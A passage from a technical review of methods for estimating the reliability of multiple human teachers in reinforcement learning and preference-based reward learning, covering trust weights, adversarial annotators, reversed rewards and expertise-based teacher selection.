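Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) do not use reward in *MTIRL*, so they have to assume that more than half the teachers are better than chance. Their learner combines the teachers' labels, treats the result as the truth, and updates its trust in each teacher based on whether their labels match it. If most teachers make the same mistake, the learner will lose trust in the ones who are correct.

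Multiplying odds is risky while the trust estimates are new, so the learner starts with a weighted vote and moves to multiplication as evidence accumulates. In the vote, each teacher's answer is weighted by the learner's trust in that teacher. The three teachers in the earlier example give 0.9 for the action and 0.6 + 0.2 against, a 53% share instead of the correct 96%. Voting is less vulnerable to a badly wrong trust estimate, but it can't treat a reliably wrong teacher's answer as evidence for the opposite answer, and still counts it slightly in favor of the wrong one.

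Guo and colleagues simulated 50 teachers, each answering about a tenth of 1,000 yes/no questions. The combined method was nearly always more accurate than voting or multiplication alone. Voting did slightly better only when all the teachers were equally reliable and below about 75% accuracy. In that case, the teachers had no differences in reliability to learn, so the estimates only added noise.

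### Errors that teachers share

Multiplying the weights is valid only if teachers make mistakes independently. Suppose five teachers with C = 0.8 all approve an action. The odds that the action is right become 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is a 99.9% chance. But if all five learned the task from the same faulty manual and always give the same answer, their labels give no more information than one label, and the chance is 80%.

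One person's repeated labels cause the same problem. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. Five "wrong" labels from that person may reflect one misunderstanding, but Advise counts them as five separate pieces of evidence. A more cautious method would count only one label per person for each state and action, but it would ignore people's corrections of their own mistakes.

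Shared errors are more dangerous in the 2025 version. The 2021 method estimates each teacher's C from that teacher's labels and the learner's policy, so teachers can't affect each other's estimates directly. Erskine and colleagues pool everyone's labels to work out the best action, then score each teacher against the result. Pooling uses the evidence more fully when errors are independent, but when several teachers share a mistake, they raise each other's scores and lower the score of anyone who disagrees.

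### Errors that occur in particular states

A single C per teacher also hides differences in reliability between states. Suppose a teacher is right 95% of the time in four fifths of the states and 20% of the time in the rest, for an average of 0.8. In the states where the teacher is usually wrong, a "right" should divide the odds by 4, but a learner using C = 0.8 multiplies them by 4. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* suggests estimating C separately for groups of states, but leaves this to future work.

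Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, go further and estimate trust for each state and action. Their example is a person who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits and so gives bad feedback only near them. Their method, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any attempt that included a given action in a given state. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest on record is 0 and the highest is 1.

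For example, if the recorded totals run from −20 to 80 and the best attempt with this action earned 60, the action scores 0.8, so approval of it has a trust of 0.8 and disapproval has a trust of 0.2. In simulations that combined REPaIR with policy shaping, the researchers kept feedback with a trust of at least 0.35, reversed feedback with a trust of 0.05 or less, and discarded the rest. With those thresholds, the learner would keep the approval and discard the disapproval.

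The score shows whether an action is compatible with success, which is a weaker requirement than being the best action. A harmless detour can appear in a very good attempt, and REPaIR would then treat a teacher who praised it as reliable. Like the other methods that use reward, REPaIR needs the reward function to be correct.

The researchers compared REPaIR with ordinary policy shaping at ten fixed values of C, on a simulated task of placing objects in bins. They varied the share of states with correct feedback from none to all. At every level of correctness, REPaIR did significantly better than at least half of the fixed values, but at most levels some fixed values did significantly better than REPaIR. The best results came from matching C to the true quality of the feedback, which again suggests that it is better to know C than to estimate it.

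They also had a real robot arm learn to grasp a cup, with a camera system as the teacher. The arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of its positions, so the camera system's feedback errors were real and concentrated in particular states. REPaIR scored 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

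### Continuous states

The methods above keep a count of labels for each state. A robot whose joints can take any angle almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network that predicts how likely each action is to be a good one, including in states without labels. If the network's prediction for an action is y, it expects the teacher to say "right" with probability

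yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

During training, the network adjusts y to make the labels it received as likely as possible. When C is low, an unexpected label changes y less, because the label could easily be a mistake.

They tested this on a simulated arm with five possible actions and a program as the teacher. Averaged over 100 random settings, total reward was 16% higher than without a teacher when all the feedback was correct. When 75% was correct, reward was 4% higher, which was not statistically significant, and when 60% was correct, there was no benefit. The learner received the true C, so a version that had to estimate C would probably do no better.

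In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) look for individual mistakes without using a task reward. They first train a network on a small set of correct labels. As new labels arrive, they keep those that fit the network's predictions and reverse some of those that fit worst. Their learners could still learn three simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with up to 40% of the labels wrong. The method requires knowing the error rate in advance and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The small set of correct labels serves as an independent check on the teacher, as reward does in the other methods.

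### Human teachers

Policy shaping worked with human teachers in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, but that learner used the same C for everyone rather than estimating it. Erskine and colleagues tested only simulated teachers and left human data to future work.

People's willingness to accept several ways of winning helped the learner in that study, but it could distort these estimates, because the methods assume that each state has a single best action. Suppose two moves are equally good, the learner chooses each half the time, and a teacher correctly approves both. The learner then calculates that each approval has a 50% chance of being correct, so it estimates C for that state as 0.5, the same value it would give a teacher who answered at random.

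Griffith and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by subtracting 10 points from the reward for any extra best action, so that only one remained. With human teachers, a developer could ask whether each action was the *best* available, but people can't answer that consistently when two actions are equally good. It would be safer to leave a state out of the estimate of C once the learner's own values for the leading actions are nearly equal.

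## Learning whom to trust from preference comparisons

People often compare clips of behaviour because nobody has written a reward for the task. Without a reward, the learner can't judge its teachers by how much reward it earns from following them, as it could with right/wrong feedback. It has to use the same answers to work out both which behaviour is good and which teachers to trust.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL, a method for learning whom to trust from preference comparisons (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning). It learns one reward model from all the teachers and a trust weight, α, for each teacher. All the teachers in the experiments are programs.

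### The trust weight

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, TriTrust predicts that a teacher will prefer the first with probability

σ(α(R₁ − R₂))

This is the Boltzmann rule with a learned α in place of β, and α can be negative. When two clips' scores differ by 2 points, a teacher with α = 1 picks the higher-scoring clip 88% of the time, one with α = 0 picks it half the time, and one with α = −1 picks it 12% of the time. The learner can still use the answers of the teacher with α = −1 by reversing them, as it could with right/wrong labels that were usually wrong.

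TriTrust learns α by gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly moves α a little in the direction that makes the teacher's answers more probable. For a single answer, the slope of the error is

[σ(α(R₁ − R₂)) − y] × (R₁ − R₂)

where y is 1 if the teacher chose the first clip and 0 if the teacher chose the second. A negative slope raises α and a positive slope lowers it.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the first clip scores 2 points more than the second, so the predicted chance that the teacher chooses it is 73%. If the teacher chooses it, the slope is (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54 and α rises. If the teacher chooses the second clip, the slope is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 and α falls. The table shows the average effect over many comparisons with the same gap.

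| How often the teacher picks the higher-scoring clip | Average push on α, starting from 0.5 | Where α settles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.34 | 1.10 |
| 50% | −0.46 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.26 | −1.10 |

A teacher's weight stops changing when the predicted share of answers matches the actual share. A teacher who answers at random therefore gets a weight near zero, and one who systematically prefers the worse clip gets a negative weight.

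"Worse" here means worse according to the current reward model, which may be wrong. A teacher gains trust by agreeing with the model's scores, which depend largely on what the other teachers have said.

### Normalising the weights and splitting the updates

Three practical problems arise when the method learns α and the reward together.

A teacher who always agrees with the reward model would make α grow without limit. The data also can't determine the scale of α, just as they can't determine the scale of β. TriTrust therefore uses tanh to keep each α between −1 and 1, then divides by the largest absolute value among the results. Raw weights of 1.5, 0.1 and −1.2 become 1, 0.11 and −0.92. Every teacher starts with a raw weight of 0.01, which becomes 1 after the division, so the method initially treats them all as fully reliable.

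The second problem is that noisy teachers keep too much influence while the weights are still separating. With normalisation alone, a teacher with a weight of 0.2 has roughly a fifth of the top teacher's influence on the reward model. TriTrust multiplies this influence by the size of the weight again, which cuts it to about 4% of the top teacher's. A teacher with a weight of −0.9 keeps about 81%, and the minus sign reverses its answers.

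This extra factor creates the third problem, which is that the method could reduce its measured error simply by giving less weight to any teacher whose answers it predicts badly. To prevent that, TriTrust makes two separate updates at each step. One changes the reward model while holding the trust weights fixed, and the other changes the trust weights while holding the reward gaps fixed.

Hosseini and colleagues tested these additions on a simulated walking robot with two reliable teachers, two noisy ones and one adversary. The full method reached a total reward of about 950. Without the extra factor, it levelled off at about 550 because the noisy teachers still affected the reward model.

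### The reversed solution

The most serious limitation is that comparisons can't determine the sign of the reward. Suppose clip A scores 3, clip B scores 1, and a teacher's trust weight α is 1. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is σ(2), or 88%. If the scores are −3 and −1 and α is −1, the chance is the same. More comparisons don't help, because flipping the signs of all the rewards and trust weights together leaves every prediction unchanged. A robot trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what its reliable teachers want.

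TriTrust deals with this through its initialization. The reward model initially scores every clip at zero and every teacher has the same weight, so the first updates amount to a vote. If reliable teachers outnumber adversarial ones, the reward starts to move in the right direction. Teachers whose preferences agree with the reward then gain trust, which moves it further in that direction.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this with four artificial teachers and no robot. Each teacher answered 256 comparisons of random sequences whose true reward the researchers knew. No two teachers judged the same pair. The researchers repeated each test with 200 random seeds and counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one.

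| Teachers | Correct, starting from zero reward | Correct, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable teachers and one adversary, the average weights were 0.84 for the reliable teachers and −0.84 for the adversary.

The 100% and the 0% are the same result, because one reliable teacher and three adversaries give the same pattern of answers as three reliable teachers and one adversary would if the goal were reversed. Any method that uses only the comparisons must treat the two cases alike, so it can't be right in both.

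The results for large random rewards are harder to explain. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the initial scores favour an arbitrary direction, but that alone should give the correct direction about half the time, not 18% or 36%. The method may also be overshooting. Judged against random scores, every teacher seems to be guessing, so the update pushes every α towards zero. The raw weights start at 0.01, and dividing by this makes the first step large enough to carry them well below zero. The reward model would then learn the opposite of what most teachers say, which would also explain why this version did better with an adversarial majority.

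This matters less in practice than it seems from the table, because an ordinary neural network typically starts with reward gaps of up to about 0.5. In that range, the method was correct in at least 92% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered adversaries.

The researchers then tested all 66 mixtures of reliable, noisy and adversarial teachers in a group of ten, running each mixture 100 times. In the 30 mixtures with more reliable teachers than adversaries, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. With equal numbers of reliable teachers and adversaries, it found the correct direction about half the time, and with more adversaries it usually learned the reversed reward.

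Hosseini and colleagues call their requirement a reliable majority, but reliable teachers only have to outnumber the adversaries. They can be less than half of the whole group because noisy teachers don't push consistently in either direction. However, a large share of noisy teachers made the outcome less certain when there were nearly as many adversaries as reliable teachers.

In the tests of weaker adversaries alongside three reliable teachers, the learned reward was correct in every run. An adversary with a β of −0.5 or −0.25 instead of −1 received a weight proportionally closer to zero. One that reversed its preferences half the time received a weight near zero, and one that did so a quarter of the time received a slightly positive weight.

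A developer usually doesn't know how many teachers are reliable. Saboteurs are unlikely to outnumber honest annotators, but a misunderstanding shared by most teachers would have the same effect as a majority of saboteurs on the comparisons it covers. The developer could detect a completely reversed reward using a few comparisons with trusted answers. If the correct reward agrees with nine out of ten of these answers, the reversed reward agrees with only one. Hosseini and colleagues leave this kind of external check to future work.

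A negative weight also doesn't prove that a teacher is mistaken or malicious, since a person with different values can receive one by answering honestly.

### Results on simulated robots

For the robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust to PEBBLE, the learner that alternates between asking for comparisons and improving its policy. Four simulated teachers each judged separate pairs of clips, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. They compared TriTrust with three methods that don't use teachers' identities:

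- PEBBLE itself, which gives every answer equal weight
- *RIME* (2024), which filters out answers that look wrong
- MCP, which mixes comparisons together to dilute the wrong ones

A fourth learner received the true reward and served as an upper reference point.

With three reliable teachers and one adversary, TriTrust did much better than RIME, PEBBLE and MCP. In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the learner with the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust earned a total reward of about 800, while RIME, the next best, earned at most 570. In a door-opening task, TriTrust's success rate stayed high, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

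One adversary in four does so much damage because its answers limit how large a gap between two clips an equal-weight model can learn. The adversary prefers the worse clip, however bad it is, so up to a quarter of the pooled answers favour that clip. When the answers split 75 to 25, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 points, even if the true gap is 10.

When a noisy teacher replaced the adversary, all the methods could learn and TriTrust's lead shrank. TriTrust still finished closest to the true-reward learner in Sweep-Into. In Cheetah-Run, it pulled ahead of the other methods only in the second half of training and matched the true-reward learner by the end.

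These comparisons favour TriTrust, partly because RIME and MCP are designed to handle individual wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that neither method was intended for a teacher who always gives the wrong answer. The simulated teachers also follow the formula that TriTrust assumes, with a β of 1, 0 or −1.

A closer comparison is with a method that uses the same reward network and is given the identity of the teacher behind each answer, but learns a number much like consistency, C, for each teacher instead of α. On the walking task it reached about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust. It also learned more slowly and fell to roughly 700 late in training. It still handled the adversary fairly well without a signed α. Much of TriTrust's advantage over RIME and MCP may therefore come from using the teachers' identities.

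In three of four pairs of teacher mixtures on the walking task, the learner did better with an adversary than with another noisy teacher in its place. With 500 comparisons, two reliable teachers, two noisy ones and an adversary led to a total reward of 533, compared with 263 when a third noisy teacher replaced the adversary. Across the four pairs, the mixture with the adversary scored 98 points more on average at 500 comparisons and 36 more at 1,000, and the difference had closed by 3,000. The learner benefits from reversed answers but not from random ones. Each figure comes from only five runs.

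Hosseini and colleagues also prove that comparisons determine the reward and the trust weights, apart from the overall direction, scale and an added constant. The proof requires shared comparisons that link the teachers. The robot experiments had no shared comparisons, so the proof doesn't cover them. In those experiments, the reward network connects the teachers instead. Learning from one teacher's clips changes the network's scores for similar clips that another teacher judged. How well this works depends on how similar the clips are.

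### Other ways to estimate a teacher's reliability

In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) use the Boltzmann rule to learn the utilities of a set of options and each teacher's reliability, β, at the same time. If all the teachers share the same utilities, the method can infer the ratios between their β values from their choices without a separate test, but not the values themselves. In a setting where agents used the learned utilities as rewards, the researchers report more accurate results than from assuming equal reliability.

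*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to score a fixed set of items, such as a list of texts. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the items' scores and estimating the workers' reliability. At each round it replaces the logistic formula with a quadratic one, which makes both estimates easier to compute and lets the researchers prove that the algorithm converges under certain conditions. In tests on real and synthetic data, it performed well with both spammers and adversarial workers. Unlike TriTrust, it doesn't train a policy, so a wrong score can't change which clips the teachers see next.

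### Judging answers instead of people

Many methods for handling noisy comparisons judge an answer by its plausibility, regardless of who gave it. *RIME* filters out answers that differ too much from its reward model's prediction. If the model gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred and the teacher chooses B, the error is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with 0.05 if the teacher had chosen A. An untrained reward model would be a poor filter, so RIME also gives the model a warm start.

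*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong answers as rare outliers. Its method can apply a correction to any comparison, but it penalises corrections so that most stay at zero. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that filter each other's data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) lets the chance that an answer is reversed vary between comparisons.

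Assessing each answer separately can catch a good teacher's occasional mistakes, which giving each person a single weight can't. It also works on datasets that don't record who answered.

However, one answer that contradicts the reward model is weak evidence about the teacher. Suppose the model is correct and a teacher is either right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. One contradicting answer multiplies the odds that the teacher is usually wrong by four. Ten answers, eight of which contradict the model, multiply those odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. A method that judges each answer separately can't use this combined evidence. Filtering also discards a consistently wrong teacher's answers, even though reversing them would make them useful.

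### Weighting answers when training language models

Recent work on language models combines the two approaches. In RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe, each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that an answer from that person is correct. Let p be the language model's own probability that the chosen response is the better one. The probability that the answer is correct is then

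w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For an annotator with η = 0.9, w is 95% if p is 70%, 69% if p is 20%, and 32% if p is 5%. Training uses the answer with weight w and the opposite answer with weight 1 − w, so in the last case it favours the response that the annotator rejected. This happens whenever p is lower than 1 − η, so p must be lower to reverse a reliable annotator's answer than an unreliable one's. The method then sets each annotator's η to the average w of that person's answers, and repeats.

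The formula has the same ambiguity as TriTrust's, because replacing both p with 1 − p and η with 1 − η gives the same fit. Cao and colleagues avoid the reversed solution by starting with models that already follow instructions well and an initial η of at least 0.5. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong answers as correct.

They added RE-PO to four methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, including the widely used DPO, and tested each on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They evaluated the trained models with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model judges whether each response is better than a reference model's. RE-PO improved the length-adjusted win rate in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. The largest gain was from 28.5% to 35.5%, for Mistral with DPO.

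That gain depends heavily on the starting value of η. The researchers started it at 0.9, but starting it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%, less than half the improvement that 0.9 gave. A simpler technique, which treats every answer as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

The datasets in those tests also didn't identify the annotators, so RE-PO used one η for everybody. Its largest improvement therefore can't have come from telling good annotators from bad ones. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. Because the comparison is with ordinary DPO, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing who the annotators were.

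### Using repeated answers

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares annotators with each other. Its method, RGPO, requires several people to judge the same pair of responses. It estimates how often each annotator chooses the first response, the second or a tie when each of these is the true answer. These estimates can distinguish someone who often picks the wrong response from someone who calls too many ties.

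RGPO uses these estimates to infer the most likely true answer to each comparison, and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie. It then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With the scaling the paper lists, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, so contested comparisons that aren't dropped still count more than half as much as unanimous ones.

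For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The length-adjusted rate rose in all 12 combinations of two datasets, two models and three training methods, and the gain was statistically significant in eight.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the reliability estimates, the two win rates were 35.8% and 42.5%, no better overall than ordinary DPO. Without the agreement weights, they were 37.5% and 45.4%, so the reliability estimates produced most of the gain.

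Some of that benefit may come from discarding doubtful comparisons. RGPO treated 29% of the comparisons in MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. When the researchers instead dropped the comparisons that annotators were least confident about, the Arena-Hard rate rose to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain, but the AlpacaEval rate reached only 36.1%.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in, so "annotator 3" could be different people on different comparisons. They found consistent differences between the positions and think these reflect real differences in how people annotate. The method improved results on this dataset too, but those gains are not good evidence that knowing individual annotators helps.

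Even with real identities, RGPO's reliability scores can be wrong for people who have answered only a few questions. On MultiPref, the average score was 0.65, and most scores below 0.4 belonged to annotators with very few answers, so a developer who removed the lowest scorers would mainly remove these annotators.

### Errors that most annotators share

RGPO treats agreement between annotators as a sign of reliability, and RE-PO relies on a model trained on people's answers. Neither can easily detect an error that most people make. If most annotators can't check the facts in a response and tend to prefer longer responses, they will look reliable, and the few who do check may lose influence.

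RAPL, a 2025 method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, estimates how reliable each judgement is and uses that estimate to weight the training of the reward model, according to Hosseini and colleagues. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper with a similar approach, adjusts the standard comparison model for how closely an annotator's answers are likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to make mistakes, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods. This approach can correct an error that everyone makes, but only if the developer has a good account of when people's judgement fails.

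### What each method needs

| Method | What it judges | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TriTrust | Each teacher | A record of who answered, and more reliable teachers than adversaries |
| Relatively Rational | Each teacher | A record of who answered, and teachers with the same utilities |
| RIME | Each answer | A reward model good enough to recognise errors |
| RE-PO | Each answer, and each teacher if known | A starting model that already ranks responses fairly well |
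| RGPO | Each teacher, and the agreement on each comparison | Several answers to the same comparison, and identities or a stand-in |
| RAPL | Each answer | An estimate of how reliable each judgement is |

Repeated answers are the most demanding of these requirements. A developer who can collect 5,000 answers can ask about 5,000 different pairs once each or 1,000 pairs five times each. Repetition makes it easier to compare annotators, but the reward model is trained on a narrower range of behaviour.

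None of the methods in the table requires a trusted test set, though some related work uses one. Czempin and colleagues (2025), for example, learn a reward and the annotators' expertise together, and use trusted answers to choose which saved version of the model to keep. For TriTrust, such a set would be most useful for checking the direction of the reward, which takes far fewer questions than measuring each teacher's reliability.

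Recording who gave each answer takes very little effort, but developers have to do it when they collect the data. Many public preference datasets omit this information, as Huang and colleagues note, so anyone using these datasets can judge the answers but not the people who gave them.

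## Matching questions to teachers with different expertise

A learner that keeps one trust weight per teacher treats a teacher as equally reliable on every question. Suppose one annotator is right about computer code 90% of the time and about poetry 60% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. If half the questions are about code and half are about poetry, both annotators average 75% and the learner gives them the same weight. Sending each question to the right annotator would raise accuracy to 90% without hiring anyone new.

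*Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) let annotators' accuracy vary with the data they were labelling. Researchers have been slower to do this in methods that learn from preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common approach gives each annotator one β for all contexts, though some recent work lets it vary with the type of context. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that TriTrust's single weight has the same limitation.

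### Reliability that depends on the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman replace the number β with a function of the two clips being compared. The rest of the Boltzmann rule stays the same, so a teacher prefers clip A to clip B with probability

σ(β(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the true reward. The simulated teachers all want the same behaviour, and differ only in which clips they can judge well. Each has a centre of expertise, and β falls along a bell curve as the clips get further from it:

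β(A, B) = a × exp(−‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²)

Here g reduces a clip to one or more features, [g(A), g(B)] lists the features of both clips, and c is the teacher's centre. The width b sets how quickly expertise fades, and a, its peak, is 1. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but then teachers would become *more* reliable further from their speciality.)

Daniels-Koch and Freedman use four teachers, with centres spread evenly across the range of the features. As an illustration, the table gives each teacher's β for three pairs of clips when the feature is a single number, the centres are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and b is 1.

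| Positions of the two clips | Teacher at 0 | Teacher at 1 | Teacher at 2 | Teacher at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| 0 and 3 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

If the clips in the first row differ by 2 points of reward, the specialist picks the better one 88% of the time, and the neighbouring teachers pick it 57% of the time.

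### Asking the most reliable teacher

Under the selection rule, each query goes to the teacher with the highest β for that pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared this rule with picking a teacher at random, using PEBBLE as the learner on two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole balance, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in walker walk it makes a two-legged figure walk. The maximum reward in each task is 1,000.

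Choosing the most reliable teacher instead of a random one raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on cartpole balance and from 259 to 890 on walker walk. Each average comes from only five runs, and some results varied widely. On cartpole balance, the standard deviation was 338 with random teachers and 334 with the most reliable teacher. On walker walk, it was 186 with random teachers and 95 with the most reliable teacher.

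The paper describes both improvements as significant. The walker walk improvement clearly is, but a t-test on the cartpole figures gives a p-value of about 0.13, so that gain could be due to chance.

Random selection is also an unusually weak alternative when all the teachers are narrow specialists. In the first row of the table above, a randomly chosen teacher would be right only 63% of the time. Most real groups probably include people who know something about the whole task, so choosing among their members would help less. The rule also ignores what each answer costs and wrongly assumes that the most reliable teacher is always the most useful one to ask.

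### Pairs that nobody can judge

Choosing the best teacher doesn't help when every teacher would judge the question poorly. For the clips at 0 and 3 in the table, the highest β is 0.007. Even if one clip were better by 100 points, the best teacher would pick it only 66% of the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call comparisons like this one *inter-domain queries*.

The formula may exaggerate the problem. It makes the two middle teachers the best judges of that pair, though neither specialises in either clip, and leaves the two specialists practically guessing. A real specialist who knows one of the clips well might at least recognise it as excellent or terrible.

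How often such pairs come up depends on how the learner chooses its questions. In the experiments above, it used *disagreement sampling*, which trains several reward models and favours pairs on which their predictions differ. This method may keep selecting pairs that nobody can judge, because random answers do little to reduce the models' disagreement. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore tried *similarity sampling*, which picks the pairs of clips with the most similar features, and a hybrid that favours pairs with both high disagreement and similar features. The table shows the average final reward and standard deviation when the most reliable teacher answered.

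| How the learner chose pairs | Cartpole balance | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Similarity sampling scored higher than disagreement sampling on walker walk and lower on cartpole balance, where it learned faster at first but then fell behind. The hybrid kept the early gain. However, with five runs each, none of the differences from disagreement sampling is large enough to rule out chance.

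Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that similarity sampling may favour uninformative questions. Their formula shows how this could happen, because similar clips usually have similar rewards. For example, if the reward rises by 4 points for each unit of position, and two clips lie equally far on either side of a specialist's centre, moving both clips closer to the centre brings their rewards closer together.

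| Distance between clips | Reward gap | Specialist's β | Chance of picking the better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.995 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 85% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.61 | 92% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.14 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.01 | 53% |

The specialist knows most about the closest pair but still judges it badly because the clips differ so little. Teachers answer most reliably when the clips are moderately different. These comparisons can also connect the specialities. If teachers compare 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, the reward model can estimate how 0 compares with 3 without a direct comparison, although errors in the three steps add up.

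### Learning expertise along with the reward

The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers gave the selection rule each teacher's true β function, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say would not be possible with real people. The results therefore show how much a learner can lose by ignoring expertise, but not how much of that loss it could recover by estimating expertise from answers.

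Testing every teacher beforehand would take many answers. Asking four teachers 50 questions on each of ten topics takes 2,000 answers, and 50 questions still give only a rough score. In their tests on the walking task, Hosseini and colleagues used between 500 and 5,000 comparisons for all of training.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose estimating expertise from how much a teacher's answers vary across similar questions, or training a neural network to predict expertise while the reward model learns. Their early attempts suggested this would be difficult.

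Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn the two together. Hosseini and colleagues describe their setting as an *offline contextual bandit*, meaning that the learner works from a fixed set of data and makes a separate decision in each situation, with no effect on later ones. Each annotator i has a coefficient βᵢ(s) that can change with the situation s. The model multiplies the difference in reward between two options by this coefficient, as TriTrust does with α. A neural network learns the reward from the same answers.

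An annotator's answers therefore affect the reward strongly in situations where the coefficient is high, and barely at all where it is near zero.

The main version of the method assumes that no annotator is adversarial, and it doesn't allow negative coefficients. This prevents the reversed solution that is a problem for TriTrust. But if an annotator is consistently wrong about one topic, the model can only ignore those answers, not reverse them.

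Even with non-negative coefficients, answers reveal only the product of a teacher's reliability and the gap in reward. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two options, the options may be nearly equal, or everyone may find them hard to judge. Comparing annotators can show who is better at a topic, which is enough to decide whom to ask, but it can't show how reliable the best annotator is. To estimate that, the model has to use what it has learned in similar situations or answers from an outside source.

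The trusted answers that Czempin and colleagues use to choose between saved versions of the model could help with this. A version that wrongly treated a topic as too hard for everyone could fit the annotators' answers well but do badly on the trusted answers, if those cover the topic.

A learner can also estimate teachers' expertise from their demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* trains a policy while estimating how skilled each demonstrator is in different parts of the environment, so the learner can copy each person where they do well. The paper reports consistent improvements over treating the demonstrators as equally skilled.

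Some methods use signs of difficulty instead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes recent work that adjusts β using clicks, the time an annotator spends, or a model's prediction of the question's difficulty. These signs can show that a question is hard, but choosing a teacher also requires knowing which teacher finds it easier than the others.

### Choosing a teacher by recent progress

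A learner can also choose teachers without estimating their expertise, by returning to whoever has recently helped it improve. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2012) describes such a learner, a robot called SGIM-ACTS that decides what to practise, whether to imitate someone, and whom to imitate. It learns from demonstrations and its own practice, not from ratings or comparisons.

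They tested it on a simulated arm with one joint, holding a ball. Fourteen numbers define a movement, seven for accelerations and seven for how long each lasts. The robot had to learn to throw the ball to different distances and heights, with a wall in the way, and to place it at different angles. Placing is harder because the arm has to be almost still when it releases the ball.

Three programs served as teachers, each with a set of demonstrations:

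- Teacher 1 could throw.
- Teacher 2 could place the ball at any angle.
- Teacher 3 could place it equally well, but the robot misread two of the seven accelerations as their opposites.

The robot could *mimic* a teacher by copying the movement with small variations, or *emulate* one by trying to get the same result in its own way. These two ways of learning from each of three teachers, plus practising alone, gave it seven strategies. The misreading affected mimicry of teacher 3 but not emulation, because the robot could still see where the ball ended up.

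After each round of practice, the robot compares how close it can get to its goal with how close it could get before. It adjusts the improvement for the number of movements it tried, and records the result under the strategy it used and the region of outcomes that contains the goal. Each strategy then has an *interest* in each region:

interest = average recent progress / cost

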